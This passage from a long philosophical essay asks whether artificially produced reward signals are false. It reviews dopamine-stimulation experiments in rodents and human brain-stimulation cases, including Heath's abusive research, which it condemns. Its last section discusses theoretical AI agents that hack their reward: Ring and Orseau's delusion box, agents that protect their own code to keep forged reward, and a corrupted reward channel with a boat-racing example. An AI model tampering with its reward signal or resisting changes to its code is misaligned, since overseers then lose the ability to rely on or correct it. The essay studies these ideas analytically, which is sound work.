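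Because the sound already predicts the sugar water, the light should normally gain no value. The laser raises the error from 0 to D, so the light should now gain some. The next day, the experimenters presented the light alone, with no sugar water. On the first trial, the rats that had received bursts with the sugar water spent more time in the port than either control group. The difference faded quickly, and over all three test trials it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The sugar water had been exactly as good as the rats predicted, so if the burst meant "better than predicted", it was false on every reading of that phrase.

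Steinberg and colleagues also gave rats a burst when the true error was negative. They replaced the sugar water with plain water, and in a later experiment with nothing. In both cases they delivered three-second trains of pulses when the rats expected sugar. Control rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats that received the bursts at the port kept going there more than the controls did, although less than before the change. A day later, with the laser off, they still approached faster than the controls in both experiments, and after the experiment with no liquid they also stayed longer.

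Another possible explanation is that the rats enjoyed the bursts as an extra reward, since all of the groups with the light-sensitive protein later poked their noses into a hole to get them. Steinberg and colleagues reply that a separate reward would need its own prediction error, and separate errors for each cue could not produce blocking. This reply does not cover the possibility that the burst and the sugar water add up to a single, larger reward. Steinberg and colleagues tested that possibility by switching on the laser while rats drank one of two flavours of sugar water. Afterwards the rats liked both flavours equally.

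This result also fits poorly with the standard theory, although Steinberg and colleagues present it as support for a prediction error. A flavour is a cue, so if bursts add value to cues, the rats should have come to prefer the flavour paired with the laser. The conflict is not decisive, because the taste arrived together with the burst, not before it, and the rats chose in their home cages, where the laser had never operated. Still, it is a reason to doubt that unblocking shows an increase in value.

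### Cues that rats will not work for

In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether stimulation gives a cue value. In their first experiment, rats learnt that a light came before a tone, without food. The experimenters then added clicks to the light on some trials and a siren on others (the sounds varied between rats). The tone still followed, and because the light already predicted it, the rats should have learnt little about either new sound. The rats received a one-second, 20 Hz burst of stimulation as the tone began on trials with clicks, but at least two minutes after the tone on trials with the siren.

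The rats then learnt that the tone preceded food. When they later heard the clicks alone, they spent more time looking for food than when they heard the siren. Control rats treated the two sounds alike. The burst had apparently taught the rats that the clicks lead to the tone, and from this they inferred that the clicks lead to food. But when they could press one lever to hear the clicks and another to hear the siren, they pressed both equally rarely. They did press to hear the tone, which had come before real food, so the test could detect value.

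With only eight rats in each group and eight bursts per rat, this is weak evidence that no value was added. In the second experiment, the two theories predicted opposite results. If rats hear two neutral sounds paired 12 times, and the second sound later comes to predict food, they will look for food when they hear the first. The effect is weaker after 48 pairings, perhaps because the rats start to treat "the second sound after the first" as different from the second sound by itself. A burst at each of 12 pairings should therefore make rats look for food more if bursts add value, but less if bursts speed up learning about the sequence, because the rats would act as though they had been overtrained. The 14 controls showed the usual preference for the first sound, but the 14 stimulated rats did not.

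In the last experiment, a light reversed which of two sounds led to food. One sound led to food only if the light came first, and the other only if it did not. Each stimulated rat had 280 trials in which the light preceded a burst. Even with a learning rate of 0.01, that many bursts would bring the light's added value to 94% of its final level, since 1 − 0.99²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.94. Yet the six stimulated rats pressed no more than the six controls to turn on the light, although they learned the reversal faster.

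These experiments seem to be strong evidence against the idea that a brief burst always adds value, but other results support it. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw one picture followed by juice and another followed by juice plus stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the second picture. Sharpe and colleagues note that rats can come to work for a cue that has been followed by bursts many times, with no other event to learn about. They also found that their rats would press a lever for the stimulation itself. They suggest that the brain uses the same burst differently when there is another event to connect with the cue.

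### Twenty pulses a second, or fifty

Rats might work for a burst because it is a reward to them. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested this at two rates of stimulation in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency*. Sharpe was the senior researcher, so the results are not fully independent of the earlier ones. Dopamine neurons usually fire at 10 to 20 Hz during natural prediction errors, but many self-stimulation experiments use 50 Hz or more. Six rats received one-second trains of pulses at 20 Hz, and five received them at 50 Hz.

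Each rat first learnt that one sound accompanied sugar pellets and another accompanied the bursts. It then learnt to press one lever for pellets and another for bursts. At first every press produced a reward. The experimenters then required an average of five presses for each reward, and later ten. The 20 Hz group pressed readily when each press gave a burst. Once a burst required more presses, these rats did not keep up their pressing for bursts, but they went on working for pellets. The 50 Hz group worked hard for both.

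In the final test, the experimenters played the sounds with both levers present but delivering nothing. In both groups, the pellet sound made the rats press the pellet lever in particular. The burst sound had no reliable effect on the 20 Hz rats, but it made the 50 Hz rats press the burst lever, about as strongly and selectively as the pellet sound made them press the pellet lever. The 50 Hz rats had learnt to expect the stimulation as a distinct outcome. Neither rate made the rats press both levers more, which is what Millard and colleagues think an increase in value would do.

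A failed laser might also explain the weak results at 20 Hz, so the experimenters repeated the unblocking experiment at that rate with nine other rats. The bursts made the rats learn about a redundant sound. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill after they ate the food that had followed that sound. These rats later spent less time at the food port when they heard the sound. The bursts had therefore taught them which food was coming, rather than just attaching some general value to the sound.

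Firing rate seems to matter more than the total amount of firing. In recordings from seven neurons, the two trains produced similar numbers of spikes over the second, but more of them came early in the 50 Hz train. The 50 Hz train also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Millard and colleagues found that the rats that learnt most from 20 Hz bursts tended to press most for 50 Hz bursts (r ≈ 0.6). They take this as evidence that both rates act on the same neurons, but with only nine rats the evidence is weak.

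There is also no sharp boundary at which a burst becomes a reward. *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (2024) reports that rats worked for brief bursts without any cue, and worked much harder when lights or sounds came with them. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026), some mice kept seeking 20 Hz stimulation after the experimenters added a foot shock at every third burst. The pulses lasted 15 milliseconds, three times as long as in Millard's experiment, and the mice did not have to press many times for each burst. An animal may also work for bursts without treating them like ordinary rewards. According to *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), five pulses at 25 Hz sustained self-stimulation in mice, but did not reproduce the effect of natural rewards on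 their choices in a more complicated task.

### How large a natural burst is

The experiments disagree partly because the researchers use different measures of what is "natural". *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) puts the length of a natural burst at about 200 milliseconds. At 20 Hz, a burst that long would contain about four pulses, but the one-second trains that Steinberg, Sharpe and Millard used at this rate contained 20, and Steinberg's three-second trains contained 60.

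Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, instead adjusted the laser until the dopamine signal it produced in each mouse's nucleus accumbens roughly matched the response to an unexpected drop of sweet water. They then flashed a light before triggering this burst, about 750 times over five days.

| Experiment | Rate and length | Pulses | Main effect |
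|---|---|---|---|
| Steinberg and colleagues | 20 Hz, 1 s | 20 | Learning about a redundant light |
| Sharpe and colleagues | 20 Hz, 1 s | 20 | Links between events, but no sign of added value |
| Millard and colleagues, slower | 20 Hz, 1 s | 20 | Learning about a particular food, but little effort to get bursts |
| Millard and colleagues, faster | 50 Hz, 1 s | 50 | A specific reward |
| Coddington and colleagues, matched to water | 30 Hz, 0.15 s | about 5 | No dopamine response to the flash |
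| Coddington and colleagues, stronger | 30 Hz, 0.5 s | 15 | A dopamine response to the flash |

Every 20 Hz train in the table has more pulses than the one that Coddington and colleagues call too strong to be natural. But the number of pulses is a poor measure of dopamine release, which also depends on the brightness of the laser and the position of the fibre. Millard and colleagues measured release in three rats and found that the 20 Hz train released less dopamine than a food pellet did. The dopamine response to the 50 Hz train matched the response to the pellet in size, but not in duration. So 50 Hz stimulation produces an unnatural pattern of firing, but the amount of dopamine that reaches the striatum may be natural.

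Coddington and colleagues saw no response to the flash in ten mice that received the matched bursts. In seven mice whose bursts were about five times as large as the response to water, the flash began to raise dopamine by itself, as a cue for a real reward would. But dopamine did not dip when the experimenters left out an expected burst.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result. The researchers stimulated the ends of dopamine neurons in the nucleus accumbens on one side of the brain, matching the strength of each burst to the mouse's response to a drop of water. A burst followed one odour on 75% of trials and never followed a second odour. Over up to 30 days, five mice developed all three signs of a prediction error. Dopamine rose at the first odour, dipped when an expected burst did not come, and rose less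 at expected bursts than at unexpected ones. Three control mice showed none of these signs.

The rise at the odour and the dip at a missing burst were small, each about 5% of the response to unexpected water. If the burst counted as a reward of 1 and arrived three times out of four, the odour's value should have settled near 0.75, ignoring the short delay. A response of 0.05 suggests the mice learnt to predict only a fifteenth of that. Campbell and colleagues suspect their stimulation was too local, or lacked something that normally accompanies a real reward.

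This probably explains much of the conflict. Coddington and colleagues measured the response to the flash as 0.0 ± 0.2, on a scale where real rewards gave their mice responses of about 1, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.05. Learning can evidently cancel part of an inserted burst of natural size, but most of the burst still arrives as a surprise after weeks of training.

### If dopamine signals something else

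All of this assumes that natural dopamine bursts signal that an outcome was better than the animal predicted. If they signal something else, a burst produced by stimulation also signals something different, or perhaps nothing.

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed in 2018 that dopamine signals errors about features of every kind, and that reward is only one of them. For a feature j, such as a tone or a taste, the error has the same form as before:

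δⱼ = φⱼ + γMⱼ(s′) − Mⱼ(s)

Here φⱼ is 1 if the feature has just occurred and 0 otherwise, and Mⱼ is the learner's prediction of how much of that feature is still to come. The theory explains why bursts taught Sharpe's rats about neutral sounds. Sharpe, Chang and colleagues had already found in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (2017) that such learning relies on dopamine. Recordings also give the theory some support. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports that neutral cues triggered less dopamine release when rats could predict them, and that dopamine in the same rats also signalled ordinary reward errors.

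An inserted burst can still be false on this theory. In Sharpe's first experiment, the light fully predicted the tone, so the correct error about the tone was 1 − 1 = 0. A burst at that moment meant that the tone was unexpected, which it wasn't. It is much less clear what a burst would mean when a rat presses a lever and nothing else happens. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, argue that the pattern of activity across many neurons indicates which prediction failed. A laser drives the neurons together, so the resulting pattern may not indicate any particular feature. Different dopamine neurons may also respond to different features even if they all compute reward errors, each from its own part of the available information, so varied responses alone don't refute the standard theory.

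In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) make the more radical proposal that animals learn backward, starting from a reward and looking for what preceded it. Suppose a bell rings ten times, and food follows twice and never comes without the bell. The chance of food after a bell is only 0.2, but the chance that a bell came before food is 1, which makes the bell a promising candidate for a cause. The animal can still get the first figure by multiplying the second by the ratio of meals to bells: 1 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. On this view, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth finding. Jeong and colleagues report that their theory fitted the results in all eight tests they ran against the standard one.

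An inserted burst would then mark an unimportant event as important. That mark would be false if it describes the event, but not if it only starts a search for the event's causes. Either way, the burst would not mean that anything had gone better than predicted.

Two studies from 2026 continue this dispute. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse given six rewards an hour should therefore learn as much in that hour as a mouse given 60, because it learns ten times as much from each. The standard formula with a fixed learning rate (α) does not predict this, but a model in which animals look back from rewards does. A defender of the formula could let α grow with the interval, but would then have to explain why it grows.

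The other study, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, responds to an experiment by Qian and colleagues that had favoured prediction errors. In that experiment, extra rewards weakened the link between a cue and its reward more when they arrived unannounced than when they had their own cue. The study argues that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as interchangeable. If so, some cue still precedes every announced reward, which would protect the original link. This explanation is reasonable, but it shows only that the experiment doesn't decide between the theories.

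Coddington and colleagues propose that dopamine sets how much an animal changes its behaviour on each trial. Dopamine would then correspond to α in the learning rule, not to the error δ. In their theory, the error signal comes from elsewhere and depends on how quickly the animal collected its reward compared with how quickly it expected to. The animal uses this signal to adjust its behaviour directly.

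An experiment with mice tested whether the laser raised the learning rate or added to the error. The mice heard a tone and got sweet water a second after it ended, and with practice they began to lick before the water came. On trials when a mouse was already licking, it was well prepared and could hardly do better than expected, so its errors tended to be negative. Suppose the average error on these trials was −0.2 and the learning rate was 0.1. Without the laser, the change would be 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02. If the laser doubled the learning rate, the change would be −0.04, and the mouse should lick less in future. If the laser instead added 0.5 to the error, the change would be 0.1 × (−0.2 + 0.5) = +0.03, and the mouse should lick more.

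When dopamine bursts that roughly doubled the natural response to water came only on trials with early licking, five mice licked less. When the bursts came only on trials without early licking, six mice licked more. This is the result expected if the bursts set the learning rate, and it is hard to reconcile with a signal that means "better than expected". Four other mice got much stronger bursts on trials with early licking, and they licked more. Coddington and colleagues conclude that strong stimulation also adds a positive error.

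If they are right about the smaller bursts, those bursts amount to an instruction to learn more from the current trial. Such an instruction isn't false, though it can be harmful when the trial is unrepresentative.

Campbell and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on the other side. In mice with no relevant training, they stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens that appear to store value and recorded the activity of dopamine neurons. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell when it stopped, as it should if the circuit computes changes in V. During long, steady stimulation, dopamine stayed slightly below its resting level. The formula predicts this too, because when V is constant and there is no reward, δ = γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is less than 1.

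So the circuit that produces the dopamine signal appears to be built to calculate δ. But this does not show how the rest of the brain uses the signal, and the licking experiment suggests that parts of the brain may use it to set the pace of learning. If both are true, then on a theory like Millikan's, where a signal's content depends on what its consumer does with it, a burst could be the correct result of a subtraction and still not mean "better than predicted" for the mechanism that receives it.

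### Natural bursts and stronger ones

The evidence suggests that dopamine bursts of about natural size act more as a teaching signal than as a reward. They make rats learn about whatever else is happening, including which food is coming, but rats work for them only when little effort is needed. If the signal describes an error, whether about reward or other features, the laser made it false in the unblocking experiments, because everything had gone as the rats predicted. If the signal only sets the rate of learning, the burst was a bad instruction. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues traced supports the first view, the licking experiment supports the second, and no experiment has ruled out either.

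Stronger bursts work as rewards. A rat that presses a lever for 50 Hz stimulation expects stimulation and gets it, so its prediction is correct. It also doesn't seem to confuse the stimulation with food. The sound that announced bursts did not send Millard's rats to the food port, and in the final test it made them press the burst lever, not the pellet lever. The stimulation could still convey something false about how good the outcome was. A strong burst therefore raises the same question as an electrode that acts on the reward signal r. Does r represent only an input to the brain, or does it represent an event or benefit that the laser did not provide?

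## People with electrodes in reward regions

Rats will press a lever for stimulation, but they can't describe how it feels. Doctors have put electrodes into similar regions of human brains since 1950, and some patients have described how the stimulation felt. These descriptions can help show whether artificial reward seems to be about anything. They are less useful as evidence about dopamine, because the electrodes are so unselective that we usually can't tell whether the current changed the reward signal r, the error δ or the stored value V.

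### Heath's patient B-19

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, did the most notorious of this work. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, most of his patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. A patient he called B-19 was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and depression. Heath wanted to see whether brain stimulation could make him heterosexual.

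For limited periods, Heath gave B-19 a button that sent current to his septal area, one of the regions where Olds and Milner's rats had worked for stimulation. B-19 pressed the button 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds. On two other occasions he pressed it 1,500 and 900 times. He protested whenever he had to give it up.

Heath wrote that B-19 reported sexual arousal and feelings of "pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)". Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, say he also reported and showed euphoria, relaxation and confidence. BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath* quotes a stronger phrase from the same paper, "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation". All of these descriptions are in the doctors' words, so we know much less about B-19's feelings than about his behavior.

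The research was also abusive. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is hard to call his consent free. Heath paid a woman $50 to have sex with B-19 in a laboratory, and stimulated B-19's brain while they did. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that Heath also tested a drug on a prisoner for the CIA, and denied it for decades. In a 1963 experiment, his group gave a man a lever and a button, and kept changing which part of his brain each one stimulated. The researchers had labelled some of the sites "rewarding" and others "aversive". *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* uses this experiment as its clear example of mind control.

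These abuses also weaken the evidence, because a man in custody has reasons to tell his doctor what the doctor hopes to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into the data.

### A woman with an electrode in her thalamus

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She controlled the strength of the current with a dial. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she soon noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. She got the most pleasure by leaving the current on at 75% of its maximum and adding short bursts at full strength. The bursts aroused her but never brought her to orgasm.

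At worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an open sore on the finger she used on the dial. She often tampered with the device to get more current, despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged for limits on her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years, as she used it compulsively, she also began to have anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself and became almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to brain stimulation.

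### A request to be a little happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a case that the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published in 2012. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. After a battery change, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked the man to rate his feelings at each one from 1 to 10.

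| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety | The patient's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 | None given |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | None given |
| 4 | 10 | None | "like being high on drugs" |
| 5 | Ecstatic, no number given | 7 | "fantastic but a bit too much" |

At 4 volts he also broke into a huge smile. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he said he felt fine but asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man went home with the setting at 3 volts and eventually stopped coming for check-ups.

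### Pleasure, or only an urge

Berridge, whose experiments separate wanting from liking, and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach argue that most so-called pleasure electrodes produce only wanting. They note that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that the current felt good. The stimulation made him want sex rather than replacing it, and made him want to press the button again. In rats, stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, another classic self-stimulation site, can make an animal eat four times as much as usual. But the rats show no more signs of liking a sweet taste, and if anything show more disgust. Berridge and Kringelbach think that a strong urge can look like pleasure to an observer, and perhaps even to the person who has it.

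Some evidence for this comes from Heath's own patients. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two of them, concludes that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator for 17 weeks. His favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that septal stimulation aroused 54 of Heath's patients to varying degrees without bringing any of them to orgasm.

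The most careful evidence comes from Schlaepfer, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Deep Brain Stimulation to Reward Circuitry Alleviates Anhedonia in Refractory Major Depression*. They put electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of three people whose depression had not responded to other treatments. All three scored 0 out of 16 on a euphoria questionnaire whether the current was on or off, and none could tell which it was. Yet within about a minute of the current starting, one man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral. He planned a visit and went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier.

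The argument is inconclusive about B-19. Heath says that his patient reported pleasure, and the lack of a direct quotation is weak evidence that the patient didn't. The argument holds only if Heath misdescribed him, which is possible given how Heath worked.

Synofzik's patient is a better counterexample. He gave his happiness the highest possible rating while the doctor controlled the current, so he had no button to feel an urge to press. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that stimulation can relieve distress, and relief may explain part of his rating at 4 volts, where his anxiety disappeared. It doesn't explain why he called 5 volts "fantastic", when his anxiety was almost as high as it had been at 1 volt. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who smiled and became euphoric when surgeons stimulated the region of the nucleus accumbens.

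Berridge and Kringelbach allow for such exceptions, and results vary widely between patients. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, a review, reports that stronger septal stimulation gave one surgeon's pain patients a feeling of well-being, while another surgeon's patients felt flushed and nauseous. Schlaepfer's patients felt no euphoria at 4 volts, the setting at which Synofzik's patient rated his happiness at 10. A small difference in electrode position or the difference between their illnesses might explain this.

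If an electrode produces only an urge, the urge is probably not false, for the same reason an order can't be false. But someone who mistakes the urge for pleasure has a false belief about their own state of mind, and this can happen even if nothing in the reward system represents anything.

### Small wins on L-DOPA

Drugs that raise dopamine throughout the brain allow larger and better controlled experiments. One is L-DOPA, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that the body converts into dopamine. Robb Rutledge of University College London led the study *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, in which 30 healthy adults played a gambling game twice, once on L-DOPA and once on a placebo. Some choices were between a small certain reward and an even chance of a larger one or nothing, and others were between similar options involving losses. Every so often the participants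 rated how happy they were at that moment.

The Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015) summarises the results. On the placebo, people were happier after large rewards than after small ones. L-DOPA raised their happiness after small rewards to the same level as after large ones. They also gambled more often for gains on L-DOPA, but not when they stood to lose. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that on L-DOPA, rewards of every size may release a similar amount of dopamine.

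This seems to conflict with *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* (Liggins, Pihl and colleagues, 2012), which found that neither of two doses changed positive mood in healthy volunteers. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a later statement of Berridge's view, relies on this result to argue that extra dopamine does not reliably increase pleasure. But both findings could be right, since L-DOPA may do little to a person's general mood and still change how good a particular win feels.

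Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, found that happiness closely followed how surprising it was that an option paid out, a kind of prediction error, and did not depend on the amount of money. Their volunteers had to learn how likely each option was to pay out, which was unrelated to the size of the payment. Suppose one option wins 80% of the time and another 30%. For someone who has learnt these odds, a win on the first is a surprise of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a win on the second is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Size did matter in the earlier gambling game, so the finding may hold only where people can learn nothing from the size of a reward.

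If happiness depends on surprise, a steady current should feel good only until the brain comes to predict it. Two patients behaved as though changes in the current mattered. Portenoy's patient added bursts to a current that was already on. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who got a "morphine like" sensation by switching his stimulator on and off. Both cases are weak evidence, because the first patient's bursts were stronger than the steady current, and nobody tested whether the second patient's sensation faded when he left the stimulator on.

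### What the feelings were about

For each case, we can ask whether the feeling attached to anything, whether the person knew where it came from, and whether they treated it as a mistake.

| Case | What the feeling attached to | Knew the source | Treated it as a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-19 | Female staff, a film, a sexual partner | Yes | No, he protested when he lost the button |
| Portenoy's patient | Her own body | Yes | No, though she asked for limits |
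| Synofzik's patient | Nothing in particular | Yes | No, he asked for more |
| Schlaepfer's patients | The cathedral, bowling | Could not tell when the current was on | No, one man carried out his plan |
| Volunteers on L-DOPA | Small wins | Uncertain, as they also took a placebo | No sign of it |

When a feeling is about something, we can compare the feeling with that thing. On L-DOPA, the volunteers were as happy about a small win as about a large one. If that happiness represents how good the small win was, it was an exaggeration, like a dopamine burst that an electrode has enlarged. The comparison is even easier in *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, where people on L-DOPA imagined future events and estimated how much pleasure each would bring. Such an estimate is plainly a prediction, and it is too high if the event turns out to be less enjoyable than predicted.

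But an artificial cause doesn't make a prediction false. The woman who wanted to go bowling said it would be "quite pleasurable", and she had enjoyed it before her depression began. Depression may have made her expect too little from bowling, in which case the current made her prediction more accurate. The man in Cologne was also right that he was in the city and had never seen the cathedral, and the current affected how much these facts motivated him.

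Chance can also determine what a feeling is directed at. After doctors switched on an electrode in one woman's subthalamic nucleus, a region that helps control movement, she behaved as if she were in love with two neurologists. Later she went on shopping binges and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money. That belief was a delusion, so it was false. Her affection for the neurologists is harder to judge. If it included a belief that they were unusually lovable, that belief may well have been false, but a person can be drawn to someone without believing they are unusually lovable.

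Synofzik's patient described only the feeling. Some philosophers would say that a mood like his has no content, just as a tickle has none. On Van de Cruys's theory, feeling good reflects how fast prediction errors are shrinking, so the man's mood might mean that things in general were going better than expected. Nothing in his life had changed between the 2-volt and 4-volt settings, so the mood would have been false about his life, though perhaps not about his brain.

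### Knowing about the current

If a feeling is based on evidence that things are going well, it should weaken when the person learns that an electric current produced it. A gambler who finds out that a win was a display error stops celebrating. De Font-Reaulx's Bayesian agent would likewise discount a feeling it knew came from an electrode.

None of the patients seems to have reacted like this. B-19 and Portenoy's patient operated the controls themselves and kept going back to them. Synofzik's patient knew the doctor was adjusting his stimulator. He compared the result to a drug, so he evidently recognised it as artificial, but he still rated it 10. Helen Mayberg, who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus about a patient who asked during surgery whether the doctors were doing something to her, then reported "a sudden feeling of great, great calm". Despite her suspicion,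 she compared the feeling to finding the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when the doctors turned the electrode off.

So knowing the source of the feeling doesn't abolish it. Knowing may still weaken it, but nobody tested this by giving these patients the same current with and without their knowledge. Schlaepfer's team hid the setting from both the patients and the people rating them. On a standard depression scale, the three patients averaged 33.7 before treatment, 24.7 after a hidden week of stimulation and 29.3 after a hidden week without it. With only three patients these figures are rough, but they suggest that the current can improve someone's mood without their noticing it. They don't show whether the effect would have been different if the patients had known.

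A better experiment would separate the effect of the current from the effect of believing it is on. Doctors would switch the stimulator on or off and, independently, tell the patient that it was on, that it was off, or that they couldn't say. The patient would have to agree to being given some false information. Doctors could also ask for two ratings, one of how happy the patient feels and one of how well their life is going. If only the second rating fell when the patient learnt that the current was on, learning this would have corrected a judgement without changing the feeling.

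As with craving, a feeling could persist even when the person knows about the electrode, and it could still be misleading. Another of Mayberg's patients saw more colours and more light in the room when the current came on. If the lamps hadn't changed, the extra brightness was an illusion, and knowing about the electrode might not have dispelled it.

### Too much, or mistaken

People can object to a state without thinking that it misleads them. When Synofzik's patient said that 5 volts was "a bit too much", he was complaining about its intensity. Portenoy's patient asked for limits much as a smoker might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes, which implies that smoking is harmful but not that its pleasure is false. Levy would probably say that she alternated between two judgements about whether to use the stimulator. Berridge could say that she had one steady judgement against using it and a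 want that repeatedly overrode that judgement. Neither explanation requires her to have thought that the stimulation was misleading her.

The patients' silence on this point doesn't prove that there was no mistake, since a man with Capgras delusion doesn't think his belief about his wife is mistaken either. Their silence matters more on Buckner's theory, which ties content to a learner's ability to detect and correct its errors. Portenoy's patient and the man with narcolepsy may be useful examples, because both repeatedly felt aroused without reaching orgasm. If their arousal included an expectation of orgasm, the expectation failed every time, and the man's impatience and anxiety look like effects of those failures. Yet he kept choosing that button for 17 weeks. Either the arousal was rewarding enough on its own, or the current kept his brain from learning that orgasm wouldn't follow.

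## Idealised learning agents that control their own reward

Nobody could say which quantity the current had changed in the brains of Heath's patients. Theorists who study artificial agents avoid this problem by specifying what an agent observes, what it maximises and how it could interfere with its reward. They then work out whether it would. Many of these agents are idealisations, and some would need unlimited computing power, but they let us ask whether a manufactured reward is false when we already know everything else about the case.

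### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that everything the agent observes passes through. At each step the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program, which turns what the world sends into what the agent receives. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent could program it to show sunshine during a storm. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that have explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists.

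| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives with its observations | Yes | It can set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged by its observations | Yes | It can produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can make its observations predictable |
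| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently | Observations it has programmed teach it nothing new |

They also calculate how confident an agent must be that the box exists before it will use it. Suppose the box exists with probability p, and the reinforcement learner would get an average reward of 0.5 without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most 0.5p + (1 − p), because the agent might get a reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 2/3. The goal-seeker needs far less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If real success takes ten steps but three forged observations would also satisfy the goal, p only has to exceed 2³ ÷ 2¹⁰, or 1/128.

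These agents need not believe anything false, despite the name of the delusion box. Each agent wrote the box's program itself, knows roughly what the box does, and gets the observations it predicted. Someone who forges a degree certificate is not deceived about their own education, although the certificate is false. Likewise, any falsehood here must be in the observation or the reward. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user, but note that it can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations accurate. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to give up accurate observations of their environment.

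In a second version, the environment can also alter the agent's code. An agent that has set its reward to 1 then only has to protect the code that keeps the box running. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simplified case it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This is awkward for a crude theory on which a signal means whatever it reliably accompanies. Because the reward is 1 whenever the agent's code is intact and lower when it isn't, the theory implies that the forged reward is a true signal that the agent has survived.

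### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, build the possibility of a false reward into their model. Every state of the world, s, has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function C connects them:

observed reward = C(s, true reward)

In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns any true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. In a real case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race. In the model, the lagoon has a high observed reward and a true reward of 0.

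If rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, the agent cannot learn from rewards alone what is truly rewarding. If the robot suspects that its reward in the shower is corrupt and bakes cakes instead, it could be wrong, because the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one and the reward in the shower correct. For every assignment of true rewards, there is an opposite assignment that produces the same observations under a different corruption function.

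Limiting the corruption helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are only two places, a kitchen and a shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The robot knows that at most one of the places is corrupt, and it observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

| True reward in kitchen | True reward in shower | What must be corrupt | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Neither | Yes |
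| 0 | 0 | The shower | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | The kitchen | Yes |
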